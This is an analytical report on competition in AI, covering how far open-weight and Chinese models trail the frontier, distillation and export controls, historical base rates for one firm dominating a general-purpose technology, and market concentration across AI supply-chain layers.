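The best open-weight AI models trailed the leading models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI compared models on an index that combines many capability tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model wasn't clearly better. The average gap was six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher score. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Its *Open-weight models* lists newer results for particular skills,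 and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has measured how far one Chinese model trails the frontier.

| Comparison | What the tests measured | Date | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed | General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 to 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
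| Open-weight and closed | Cyber capability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American | General capability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | General capability | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |

The gap in cyber capability between open-weight and frontier AI models seems to have narrowed. It was six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in August.

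The average for Chinese models doesn't include Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best American models in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the part of a website or app that users see). But it trailed the best American models in a CAISI comparison that relied on a single set of 41 hacking tasks, by a margin The Decoder described as wide. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. The American lead therefore seems to have survived Kimi K3, though not equally in every skill.

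All these figures depend on how researchers define the gap, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, because new models come out at irregular intervals and two models rarely have the same score. Epoch's index gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, 153.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. It was more than eight months behind measured from the release of GPT-5, which it outscored, but five months behind measured from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which it did not. Drawing a straight line between the two American models' scores and release dates gives a lag of just under seven months.

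Percentage gaps are harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 scored about 4% below GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later, but that percentage depends on where Epoch started its scale.

The true gaps are probably somewhat larger than the published ones. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them for public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models private. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimated that leading closed models were less than a year ahead of open ones, a much shorter lead than the American one in atomic bombs. Even a lead of a few months could matter more if AI speeds up AI research. American developers have also stayed in front on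 Epoch's index since 2023, though their lead has never exceeded 14 months.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation is a kind of reverse engineering in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer never sees the stronger model's weights, but it gets worked examples that would have been expensive to create, and it can collect them through an ordinary customer account.

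A distilled model is likely to be strongest on the kinds of questions its developer asked the original model. This might explain part of Kimi K3's uneven record. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for its weak hacking results. American developers train their models to refuse many hacking requests, so there would be fewer good answers to copy. That explanation is plausible, but Kimi K3's developer could also have put less effort into hacking skills.

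Leading developers can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning, limiting how much each customer can ask, and closing suspicious accounts. These measures slow copying but can't stop it, because a model that answers customers' questions also answers a rival posing as a customer. A developer could keep its best model for internal use, but it would give up the sales that pay for the next one. Distillation still leaves the follower somewhat behind, since copying can't start until the stronger model is available.

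### Export controls

In October 2022, the US began restricting the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it has changed the rules several times since. The controls target computing power because it is much harder to copy than ideas. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published on November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's.

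A site with 7% of another's capacity is about fourteen times smaller. If the computing power of the largest site tripled every year, roughly as spending on frontier models had been doing according to Vipra and Korinek, it would take nearly two and a half years to grow fourteenfold. Chinese models were only seven or eight months behind on most measures, so computing power can't be the only factor. Chinese developers can also read published research, distil American models and rent computers abroad. The comparison covers only two sites, and a country with many medium-sized data centres may be less far behind overall than the gap between its largest site and the world's largest suggests.

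The controls may also take time to have an effect, because a model released today reflects chips its developer obtained a year or more ago. If so, the gap in capability should widen as American companies bring more sites like Colossus 2 into use. But export controls give Huawei customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, and their money helps it improve its chips. Britain's rivals had a similar reason to invest in radio once they could no longer rely on British cables.

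## How often one firm took the market

Economies of scale, network effects, patents and slow imitation can each let one firm dominate a market, but none always does. The count of how often this happened depends on which technologies are included, which market represents each one, and how large a share is enough. This report defines winner-take-all as one firm holding at least 70% of a market for at least ten years. The choices of technology and market affect the count more than the threshold does.

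### Which technologies to count

The best-known long list of general-purpose technologies comes from *Economic Transformations* (2005), by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. It has 24 entries, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology, but most can't be used to count winners. Nobody has sales figures for bronze or the wheel. The factory system, mass production and lean production are ways of organising work, which no firm sells. Biotechnology and nanotechnology cover too many unrelated products to have one market each. The entries with a measurable market are roughly steam engines, railways, iron steamships, internal combustion engines, motor vehicles, electricity, aircraft, computers and the internet.

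Jovanovic and Rousseau give a much shorter list of technologies that changed both household life and how firms do business: steam, electricity, internal combustion and information technology.

The two lists differ mainly because they use different definitions of a general-purpose technology. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, describe a narrow definition, which requires a technology to have many uses, and a broad one, which also admits a technology with a single use if most of the economy uses it. Electricity meets both definitions, but railways meet only the broad one because their single use is transport. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey prefer the broad definition, partly because the narrow one usually leaves at most one technology in each era. The narrow definition also leaves only four cases for calculating a base rate, which is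 very few.

The broad definition also has problems. Mokyr (2006), in *Economic Transformations*, a review of the book, asked why the list included ships and printing presses but not the screw, which goes into almost every machine. He doubted that a technology with one final output belongs in the same class as electric power, which is used to make many other goods.

Bekar and his co-authors define general-purpose technologies by how they work, not by their effect on the economy, so lasers qualify even though they caused little disruption. A list of only the technologies that disrupted the economy couldn't show how often general-purpose technologies do so. For the same reason, a list of markets famous for their monopolies can't show how often monopolies happen.

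### Ten markets

The table uses US data except for steam engines, where the data are British. The telephone isn't on the 2005 list, but it fits the broad definition. Steamships and aircraft are missing because their builders' shares are hard to measure over long periods. Most of the figures are approximate.

| Market | Leader's peak share | Years above 70% | Main cause | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
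| Steam engines, 1775–1800 | Boulton and Watt, 28–44% | 0 | Patent | Patent expired |
| Railways | Seven groups, averaging 12% of earnings | 0 | Bankruptcies and mergers | Regulation, then trucks |
| Electricity supply | Largest holding companies, about 15% each | 0 nationally | Exclusive local franchises | 1935 act broke up the groups |
| Electrical equipment | General Electric, about 60% | 0, but perhaps 10 in lamps | Merger and shared patents | Patents expired, foreign competitors |
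| Telephones | Bell, nearly 100% under its patents; 83% in 1939 | More than 50 | Patents, then acquisitions and network effects | Government break-up, 1984 |
| Motor vehicles | Ford, about 55% | 0 | Economies of scale | General Motors overtook it |
| Mainframes | IBM, 70–80% | About 15 | Switching costs | Smaller computers |
| PC operating systems | Microsoft, about 95% | About 30 | Network effects | Still leads, but not on phones |
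| Microprocessors for PCs | Intel, 80–90% | About 30 | Software compatibility, economies of scale | Rival designs are eroding it |
| Internet search | Google, about 90% | More than 15 | Quality, data and default settings | Still leads |

Five of the ten markets had a winner. Three of the rows need some explanation.

### Railways

In 1876 the Pennsylvania Railroad was the world's largest freight carrier, but a customer that could ship its oil on other railways still beat it. Christian Catalini, a researcher at MIT's Sloan School of Management, describes what happened when one of the Pennsylvania's affiliates started refining oil. Standard Oil, which supplied most of the railway's oil traffic, told the affiliate to stop. The Pennsylvania's head, Tom Scott, refused, so Standard Oil moved its freight to other railways. The Pennsylvania cut its prices to attract other customers, sometimes paying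 back more than the whole cost of shipping. A strike in 1877 drained its treasury, and Standard Oil bought the affiliate's assets.

Consolidation came later. More than 100 railways went into receivership after the Panic of 1893, and investment bankers used the bankruptcies to assemble larger systems. By 1906, according to *Consolidations*, a short history of railway finance, seven groups controlled most of the country's track and had 85% of the industry's earnings. That is an average of about 12% per group.

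However, single groups dominated some regions and routes: James J. Hill in the Northwest, the banker J. P. Morgan's interests in the Southeast, and the Vanderbilt family's railways between New York and Chicago. The groups also shared directors and had informal alliances. If they had always acted together, their 85% of earnings would have passed the 70% threshold, but the share figures alone don't show how far they did.

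The government limited both railroad mergers and rates. In 1904 the Supreme Court broke up a company that combined the interests of Hill and his rival E. H. Harriman. The ruling established that the federal government could dismantle trusts that restrained trade, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Center. In 1906 the Hepburn Act let the Interstate Commerce Commission set maximum rates.

A merger now before regulators shows how much a firm's market share depends on how the market is defined. Union Pacific wants to combine with Norfolk Southern in an $85 billion deal that would create the largest railway company in American history (Baratta, 2026, *Regulators Finally Poised to Review America's Biggest Rail Merger*). Critics say the new company would control more than half the freight market, while Union Pacific (2026) says it would have less than 11%. Both figures could be right if Union Pacific's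 market is at least four and a half times as large as the critics', presumably because it includes trucks.

### Electrical equipment

General Electric began in 1892, when Edison's company merged with a rival, Thomson-Houston. Its main competitor was Westinghouse, and each company held patents that the other needed. In 1896 they stopped suing each other and pooled the patents. The agreement allotted 62.5% of the business to General Electric and 37.5% to Westinghouse. The two companies led the market for generators and other heavy equipment for most of the twentieth century. General Electric was usually the larger, but Westinghouse was always big enough to keep it from taking the whole market.

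General Electric came closer to winning in lamps. In the early 1900s it secretly owned 75% of the National Electric Lamp Company, its apparent competitor. Together they were selling roughly 80% of American lamps when the government sued in 1911. The settlement made General Electric sell under its own name but let it keep National's factories. The two companies' combined share had probably been above 70% for about ten years, so lamps may narrowly pass the test.

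By 1921 General Electric's own share of lamp sales was 69%, barely under the threshold. It also licensed its patents to Westinghouse, which had 16% of the market, and to smaller firms with another 8%, so lamps made under its patents accounted for 93% of sales. General Electric set Westinghouse's lamp prices, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 1926.

### Microprocessors

Intel released the first commercial microprocessor, the 4004, in 1971 and had strong competitors for the next ten years. The Apple II used a chip from MOS Technology, and many other small computers used one from Zilog.

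The turning point came in 1981, when IBM put an Intel chip in its personal computer. Other companies copied the machine, and programmers wrote software for it that wouldn't run on a Motorola or Zilog chip without changes. Anyone choosing a processor for a new PC then had a strong reason to pick one that ran the existing software.

IBM didn't want to depend on one supplier, so Intel licensed its design to AMD, a smaller chip maker. But when Intel introduced a much better processor in 1985, it refused to share the design, and AMD didn't release its own version until 1991. By the mid-1990s Intel was selling more than 80% of the processors in PCs, and the revenue paid for factories that few competitors could afford. AMD later won as much as a quarter of the market and complained that Intel was paying computer makers not to buy AMD's chips. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion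 over its rebates, though EU courts later annulled the fine.

Intel's share of all processors fell mostly because of smartphones, which use chips based on designs from Arm, a British company, rather than Intel's. The world now buys far more of these chips than PC processors. In 2020 Apple also began replacing Intel's chips in its computers. Intel still had a large majority of the market for processors that run standard PC software, but its share of all processors was small.

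### From a count to a probability

The narrow list needs one market for each of its four technologies. The fairest choice is the market for the machine itself, which gives steam engines, electrical equipment, motor vehicles and mainframes. Only mainframes had a winner. The wider list includes all ten rows, five of which had a winner.

One winner in four cases is 25%, but such a short record could easily have had no winners at all, and it would be unwise to forecast a probability of zero on the strength of four cases. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

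probability = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Here k is the number of winners and n is the number of cases. The rule assumes that before anyone looks at the record, every underlying rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After the record is in, the weight on a rate p is proportional to:

p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The average of p with those weights is (k + 1) / (n + 2), which gives (1 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 33%, for the narrow list and (5 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 50%, for the wider list.

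The last column of the next table uses the same weights to give the range that contains the underlying rate with 90% probability, if the rule's assumptions hold.

| List | Share needed for ten years | Winners | Laplace's rule | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 70% | 1 of 4 | 33% | 8–66% |
| Narrow | 50% | 2 of 4 | 50% | 19–81% |
| Wider | 70% | 5 of 10 | 50% | 27–73% |
| Wider | 50% | 6 of 10 | 58% | 35–80% |

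Lowering the cut-off to 50% adds only one winner, General Electric. Ford sold more than half of American cars for just a few years in the early 1920s, General Motors reached about half around 1962 but did not stay there, and Boulton and Watt never had more than 44%.

The intervals are very wide. If the wider list had forty cases instead of ten, and half of them had winners, the interval would shrink to about 37–63%. But there aren't forty general-purpose technologies with good sales records, so the record is too small to support a base rate for winner-take-all outcomes to the nearest 5%.

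### Which layer to count

Every technology has several layers, and the number of winners depends on which layer is counted. Personal computers came from dozens of manufacturers, and since the 1980s the largest has seldom had much more than a quarter of the market. But nearly all of their machines ran Microsoft's operating system. If the narrow list uses PC makers instead of mainframes to represent computing, none of its four cases has a winner, and Laplace's rule gives 17% instead of 33%.

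The wider list has a related weakness. Operating systems and search are on it partly because Microsoft and Google won those markets. PC makers and internet service providers would be equally reasonable choices, and neither market had a national winner. Replacing operating systems and search with these two leaves three winners in ten cases.

It would also be easy to find many more winners. The railways had no dominant owner, but the Pullman Company ran nearly all of the country's sleeping cars for decades. Suppose each layer of a technology had a 20% chance of producing a winner, independently of the others. The chance that a technology with five layers would have at least one is:

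1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

Most technologies can include a market that one firm won, even if a single winner is unusual in any particular market. A base rate is only useful if the person counting chooses the market before looking at who won it.

### National, local and world markets

No electricity company won the national market, but a household usually had only one supplier, and many towns had only one railway. Counting those two rows as local markets would raise the wider count to seven winners in ten, or 67%. Looking at Britain and France at the end of the 1940s would have the same effect, because both governments had by then nationalised their railways and electricity supply, creating national monopolies by law.

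Boulton and Watt's share of steam engines also varied by place. In *The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain, 1700–1800*, Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann (2011) count 77 Boulton and Watt engines and 44 Newcomen engines in London, so the firm built 64% of the two types there. In Northumberland, where coal was cheap, it built 20 out of 183, or 11%. The London figure may be too high, since some research suggests that historians have exaggerated the firm's dominance in the city.

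Fewer firms count as winners when market share is measured worldwide. Bell had 83% of American telephones in 1939, but only about half of the world's telephones were in the United States, so its world share was around 40%. IBM's share of mainframes outside the communist countries was close to the 70% threshold, and it isn't clear whether it was above or below. Microsoft, Intel and Google clearly pass. That leaves three or four winners in ten, which gives a base rate of 33% to 42% under Laplace's rule of succession.

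A single country has dominated a world market more often than a single firm has. American companies together held more than 70% of the world market in mainframes, PC operating systems, PC microprocessors and search. The United States also built more than 70% of the world's motor vehicles from before the First World War until the early 1950s, although no American car maker came close to that share. Britain built nearly all of the steam engines of the eighteenth century. If these six cases count as wins, Laplace's rule gives a 58% chance that a single country will dominate, compared with 33% to 42% for a single firm in the same world markets. A country could also keep its lead when its leading firm was overtaken, as America did when General Motors passed Ford.

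### When to start counting

An early monopoly can end before a technology becomes important. Before Boulton and Watt, a syndicate called the Proprietors of the Invention for Raising Water by Fire controlled steam power through a patent that covered the Savery and Newcomen engines until 1733. The syndicate worked through agents and licensees and, according to Nuvolari and colleagues, charged royalties of up to £350 a year.

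The Proprietors controlled their whole market for more than ten years, so they arguably pass the test. Including them would raise the narrow count to two winners in four, or 50%. But almost all of their engines pumped water out of mines, so steam was not yet a general-purpose technology.

Excluding the Proprietors for that reason makes it harder to count IBM as a winner. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, with no obvious date when it became one. Jovanovic and Rousseau start the information technology era in 1971, when computers first reached one percent of the capital stock in the median industry. IBM's share was above 70% from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, so by their date its dominance was nearly over when the era began. A small change in the starting date could therefore remove IBM,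 the only winner on the narrow list.

Bell's patents gave it nearly the whole American telephone market while that market was small, but it lost much of its share after the patents expired and the number of telephones grew rapidly. A firm that controls a small new market may not be able to keep control as the market grows.

### Famous monopolies and forgotten ones

People remember monopolies better than ordinary competition, and sometimes they remember a monopoly that never existed. Lord's claim that Boulton and Watt built practically all of Britain's steam engines went uncorrected for decades, until other historians counted the engines. A list compiled from memory is therefore likely to overstate how often one firm took the market.

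Case selection can also favour the opposite conclusion. Catalini argues that AI will have many competing suppliers because that is how general-purpose technologies have turned out, citing steam, electricity, the combustion engine and the railways. None of the four had a national winner in the table. He omits the telephone and the PC operating system, which did. He accepts that winner-take-all dynamics are more extreme in software than in hardware and infrastructure, so his examples come mostly from the technologies that support his conclusion. His point about value is stronger. He cites an estimate that American railways in 1890 earned a private return of 3.5% a year, while their return to society as a whole was 48%. Even a railway with 70% of the market might not have captured most of that benefit.

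Secrecy can hide monopolies too. Before 1911, General Electric's control of National was secret, so anyone who compared lamp sales would have seen two competitors, neither with more than half of the market. Such errors are probably rarer than mistakes like Lord's, because lawsuits tend to expose them, but the true number of past winners could still be a little higher than the record suggests.

### Cases that depend on each other

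Laplace's rule treats each market as an independent trial, but several of these markets were closely connected. IBM chose both Intel's chip and Microsoft's operating system for its 1981 PC, and that choice helped both suppliers win their markets. Google's search engine reached its first customers through PCs that ran Microsoft's software.

Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, explains why inventions in an industry such as computing come in chains. An inventor often can't know what other industries would do with a new product. Once an early version is on sale, others can see who buys it and design something that works with it. He notes that the computer industry alone launched several clusters of general-purpose technology in this way. The industry's four rows in the table are therefore closer to one connected sequence than to four independent trials.

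Ownership also overlapped. Morgan helped finance the merger that created General Electric, his interests dominated railways in the Southeast, and his firm backed the change of management at AT&T in 1907. General Electric founded Electric Bond and Share, one of the largest electricity holding companies, and owned it until the 1920s.

If mainframes, operating systems, microprocessors and search count as one case, there are seven cases, and one firm took the market in two of them, computing and the telephone. Laplace's rule gives 33%, with a 90% interval of 11% to 60%. This is probably the fairest single estimate of how often one firm takes a national market, because it uses every technology in the table without counting computing four times. Adding iron steamships and aircraft as two more cases without a winner would reduce it to 27%. It is uncertain whether aircraft belong in that group, because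 Boeing led the market for jet airliners for decades.

### What survives the tests

All five national winners were in communications or computing. If five winners had been picked at random from the ten markets, the chance of getting exactly those five would have been 1 in 252. If the computing markets are counted as one case, there are only two winners, computing and the telephone, and the chance of getting that pair is 1 in 21, which is much weaker evidence. The pattern still deserves some weight because economic theory gives a reason to expect it. Telephone subscribers wanted to reach one another, and computer buyers wanted machines that ran the software they already had. A steam engine or a car works equally well if the neighbours buy a different make. Search is the exception, since users give up very little by switching.

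Scale alone has not been enough for one firm to take the market. Railways, electricity companies, electrical manufacturers and car makers all had large fixed costs, but these industries ended up with either a few large firms or many local monopolies. Lowering the cut-off to 50% adds General Electric, which owed much of its position to patents, but no railway or car maker.

Winners usually lasted a long time, and direct competitors rarely displaced them. IBM's fifteen years are the shortest run in the table, and it lost its position mostly to smaller kinds of computer. The government broke up Bell. Microsoft's competitors beat it on phones, but Windows stayed dominant on PCs. Intel is a partial exception, because AMD took customers from it with chips that ran the same software. The ten-year condition explains some of this durability, since it excludes any firm that led for less time. Three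 of the five runs may not be over.

A firm that dominated one layer also seldom controlled the whole technology. Microsoft had to work with PC makers it didn't own, and Intel's customers could turn to AMD. Bell was the main exception. It made the equipment, ran most local exchanges and owned the long-distance lines, and it kept all three partly because regulators let it.

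## How concentrated AI is, layer by layer

AI could have a dominant firm in one layer and many competitors in the next, as personal computers did when dozens of manufacturers depended on Microsoft. Akimitsu calculated an HHI for each layer from figures available in July 2026. The table runs from the models people use up the supply chain to the machines that make the chips.

| Layer | What it supplies | Largest share | HHI |
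|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Text, code and other output for users | 19% | About 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | Rented computers in data centres | 63% for the top three firms | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | Tools for laying out a chip's circuits | 74% for the top three firms | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Fast memory stacked beside an AI processor | 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | Joining a processor and its memory into one unit | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
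| Leading-edge lithography | Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

Only models and cloud computing fall below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. Akimitsu concludes that regulators pay most attention to the least concentrated part of AI. The supporting evidence is good for the chip layers but much weaker for models.

### Checking the figures

The model figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. On July 20, 2026, the most-used supplier had 19% of OpenRouter's activity, and every other supplier had less than 16%. The true index is probably higher, because developers who sign up for such a service have usually decided not to rely on one company. The data also exclude people who use ChatGPT on their phones and banks that have their own contracts with Anthropic.

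The cloud figure covers all the cloud services that businesses rent, including website hosting, file storage and AI. It also measures each firm's share of revenue, which may differ from its share of the computers that can train AI models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 63% of this market, and with an index of 1,410, none of them can have more than about 29%.

The three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. If the largest has 57% of the market, a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 4,174 means that the other two have a little over 21% each. A chip company that falls out with one supplier can buy from the others if they have spare capacity.

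The packaging index is just 90², the square of TSMC's percentage share as estimated by the research firm TrendForce. The estimate covers CoWoS, TSMC's own name for its packaging method, so TSMC's share is bound to be high. A broader market that included Intel's and Samsung's methods would look less concentrated.

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of machines that print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, so Akimitsu set the lithography index at its maximum without needing sales data. Chip makers can produce fairly advanced chips on older machines, but at a higher cost.

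Nvidia supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run models. Akimitsu gives no index for accelerators because the data cover only the leader's share, but Nvidia's share alone would contribute 7,396 (86²). Accelerators, packaging and lithography each have a firm above the 70% threshold for winner-take-all. ASML has the strongest case for also meeting the ten-year condition, since it has never had a competitor in these lithography machines.

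Chip companies also compete as buyers, because a company that buys most of a scarce input can hold back its rivals without making the input itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates how much of the world's advanced chip-making, packaging and memory capacity Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It calculates the parts used from the number of chips each company produced, then compares the total with what the world's factories could make.

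Further up the chain, the dominant supplier is often a country. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need, which gives an index of 9,804. Many countries have the aluminium ore that yields gallium as a by-product, but Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Other countries with the ore could produce it, although building the plants would take time and a new producer would risk another price war.

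### Revenue, customers and rankings

The model layer can look fragmented or highly concentrated, depending on the measure.

| Measure | Period | Leader | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models released | 2025 | Many developers, none dominant | About 490 |
| Usage through OpenRouter | July 2026 | One supplier with 19% | About 1,150 |
| Revenue of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | July to September 2026 | Anthropic or Google | At least 3,480 for these three |
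| Business spending on direct access to models | 2026 | Anthropic, 55% | At least 3,025 |
| American consumers who pay for AI | April 2026 | OpenAI, about 83% of them | None, because some pay several companies |
| Capability | November 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | None, because a ranking has no shares |

The release count uses Epoch AI's database, which lists 164 models for 2025. Few of them can have been close to the most capable models of the time, and the count gives an obscure model the same weight as ChatGPT. An index of 490 is equivalent to about 20 developers with equal shares, but this is a poor guide to how many companies customers choose between.

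Revenue looks more concentrated. Anthropic reported $17 billion for the three months to September 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Most of it came from customers who pay by the amount of text their software processes, according to *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026). OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the same quarter, according to an unnamed source cited in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

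Google's revenue from models is harder to find because its parent company, Alphabet, reports its cloud business as a whole. Google Cloud had revenue of $30.71 billion in the third quarter, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That total includes storage, office software and rented computers, and some of it comes from Anthropic, which uses Google's chips.

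The index can still have a lower limit. If Google earned G billion dollars from AI models in the quarter, the HHI for the three companies alone would be:

10,000 × (17² + 10² + G²) / (17 + 10 + G)²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is lowest, at about 3,480, when Google's model revenue (G) is 14.4. Other suppliers would lower the index, but they would need at least 28% of all model revenue to bring it below 1,800. Anthropic's share would be at most 17/27, or 63%, even if Google's model revenue were zero, so it doesn't meet the 70% threshold. Google could lead only if more than half of its cloud revenue came from models.

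These estimates are only as reliable as the revenue figures behind them. The Straits Times notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue in different ways. Annualised figures, which scale up a recent period's sales to a full year, can be even less reliable. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. The lower figure is much more plausible, because a company that earned $10 billion in a quarter while growing 50% a quarter would have ended that quarter earning about $45 billion a year.

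Businesses and consumers also prefer different companies. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on APIs, which let a customer's software use a model directly. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has a stake in the result. Its estimate also leaves out much of what Google sells, because Google includes AI in its office software and cloud packages.

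OpenAI is far ahead among American consumers in the card records that Egan and colleagues studied. But most people who use AI don't pay for it. Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua, and card records miss nearly all of them.

### Two claims of a duopoly

In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic had formed a duopoly and that Google had fallen to fifth place, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 台灣產經新聞網 (*OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五*, 2026). In December, Pejic, who writes about technology and finance, argued in Fortune that AI had become a race between Anthropic and Google.

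SemiAnalysis based its claim on sales growth. Programming accounted for more than 70% of API revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic were adding about the same amount of annualised revenue every month. But it warned that Meta might overtake Google within six months and make the market a three-way contest.

Pejic's argument is mostly about money. Anthropic raised $107 billion in its November initial public offering, including a private sale of shares, and Google can fund its models with profits from its other businesses. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, and Pejic expects investors to accept its shares only at a heavy discount.

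OpenAI could still raise private money. In November it was raising funds at a $1.25 trillion valuation and had completed $11 billion of the round. Its revenue was growing about as fast as Anthropic's. Google also faces some financial pressure. Alphabet spent a record $51.4 billion on data centres and other capital projects in the third quarter, and its free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

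The two claims are less than five months apart and have only Anthropic in common. The published revenue figures fit the July claim better, but they can't rule out the December one while Google's model revenue is unknown. A duopoly also wouldn't be winner-take-all, because neither of two equal firms would have close to 70% of the market.

### Many developers in two countries

Akimitsu also calculated an index by the home country of each model's developer. It rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, while the index by developer stayed near 500.

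Model releases can be spread across many developers but concentrated in a few countries. If 20 developers each release 5% of the models, the index by developer is 20 × 5², or 500. If ten of them are American and ten are Chinese, each country has 50%, and the index by country is 50² + 50², or 5,000. The country index can therefore rise without any developer growing, as long as the two countries produce a larger share of the models.

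A likely reason for the rise is that the United States and China have the investors, engineers and computing power that developers in most other countries lack. New developers also tend to start near established ones, as Anthropic and Detroit's car companies did. This increases both the number of firms and the country's share.

The 2026 figure is uncertain because it covers only 23 models, released through July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would give an index of exactly 5,539. If two of the leader's 16 had come from the second country, the index would have been about 4,930. The figure for 2025, the last full year, is more reliable. Chinese developers released 79 of that year's 164 models and American developers released 68, which gives an index of at least 4,040, still far above the 2023 level.

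Which country leads depends on the measure. Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, and models from American developers had 33%. But the companies with the most revenue are American. Developers can run an open-weight model without paying the company that made it, so Chinese models can be widely used while their creators earn little.

No country dominates every layer of the chain. About 92% of the most advanced processors come from factories in Taiwan, two of the three memory makers are South Korean, and ASML is Dutch. The United States leads in accelerators, cloud computing and model revenue, while China leads in refining minerals. Both countries therefore depend on layers they don't control. The United States has more influence than China over the chip layers because the main suppliers are in countries friendly to it.

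### How control of one layer spreads to another

A firm that controls an input can keep rivals out of the market that needs it, which economists call vertical foreclosure. The Bell System did something similar to rival makers of telephone equipment by buying from its own manufacturer.

In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect established firms to dominate AI. They build on the economist David Teece's 1986 explanation of why inventors so often lose out to other firms. If rivals can copy an invention, the profits go to whoever owns the complementary assets, meaning the other things needed to sell it. The paper lists six for AI: computing facilities, the ability to serve models to many users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and the data that users generate. Established firms control most of these, so new companies would have to build applications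 on other companies' models, much as app developers depend on Apple and Google.

Anthropic, founded in 2021, now has higher reported revenue than OpenAI, which suggests that the prediction was too strong. But Anthropic needed money and computing power from Amazon and Google to get there, so complementary assets did matter, because they determined which companies it had to deal with.

These partnerships give the developer computing power and give the cloud company a stake and a large customer. They could also leave other developers with less capacity or worse terms. The Federal Trade Commission published a study of such deals in 2025. The supplier has considerable power even without a formal exclusive contract. Nolan reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, attributed mainly to computing power bought at short notice, after a profit of $974 million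 in the second. Anthropic has since committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is more than thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

Google has also agreed to provide its rival Anthropic with up to a million Google AI chips, and according to SemiAnalysis the contract gave Google no right to take them back. SemiAnalysis called this a structural mistake that left Google short of computing power for its own models. The deal may have been better for Google than SemiAnalysis suggests, since Google Cloud's operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion in a year. If Google profits from Anthropic's growth, it also has less reason to cut Anthropic off.

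Bundling lets a company with a strong hold on customers extend that control to the model layer. Google, for example, can get its models to businesses through the office software they already buy. Market-share figures miss some of this effect because there is no separate AI sale to count.

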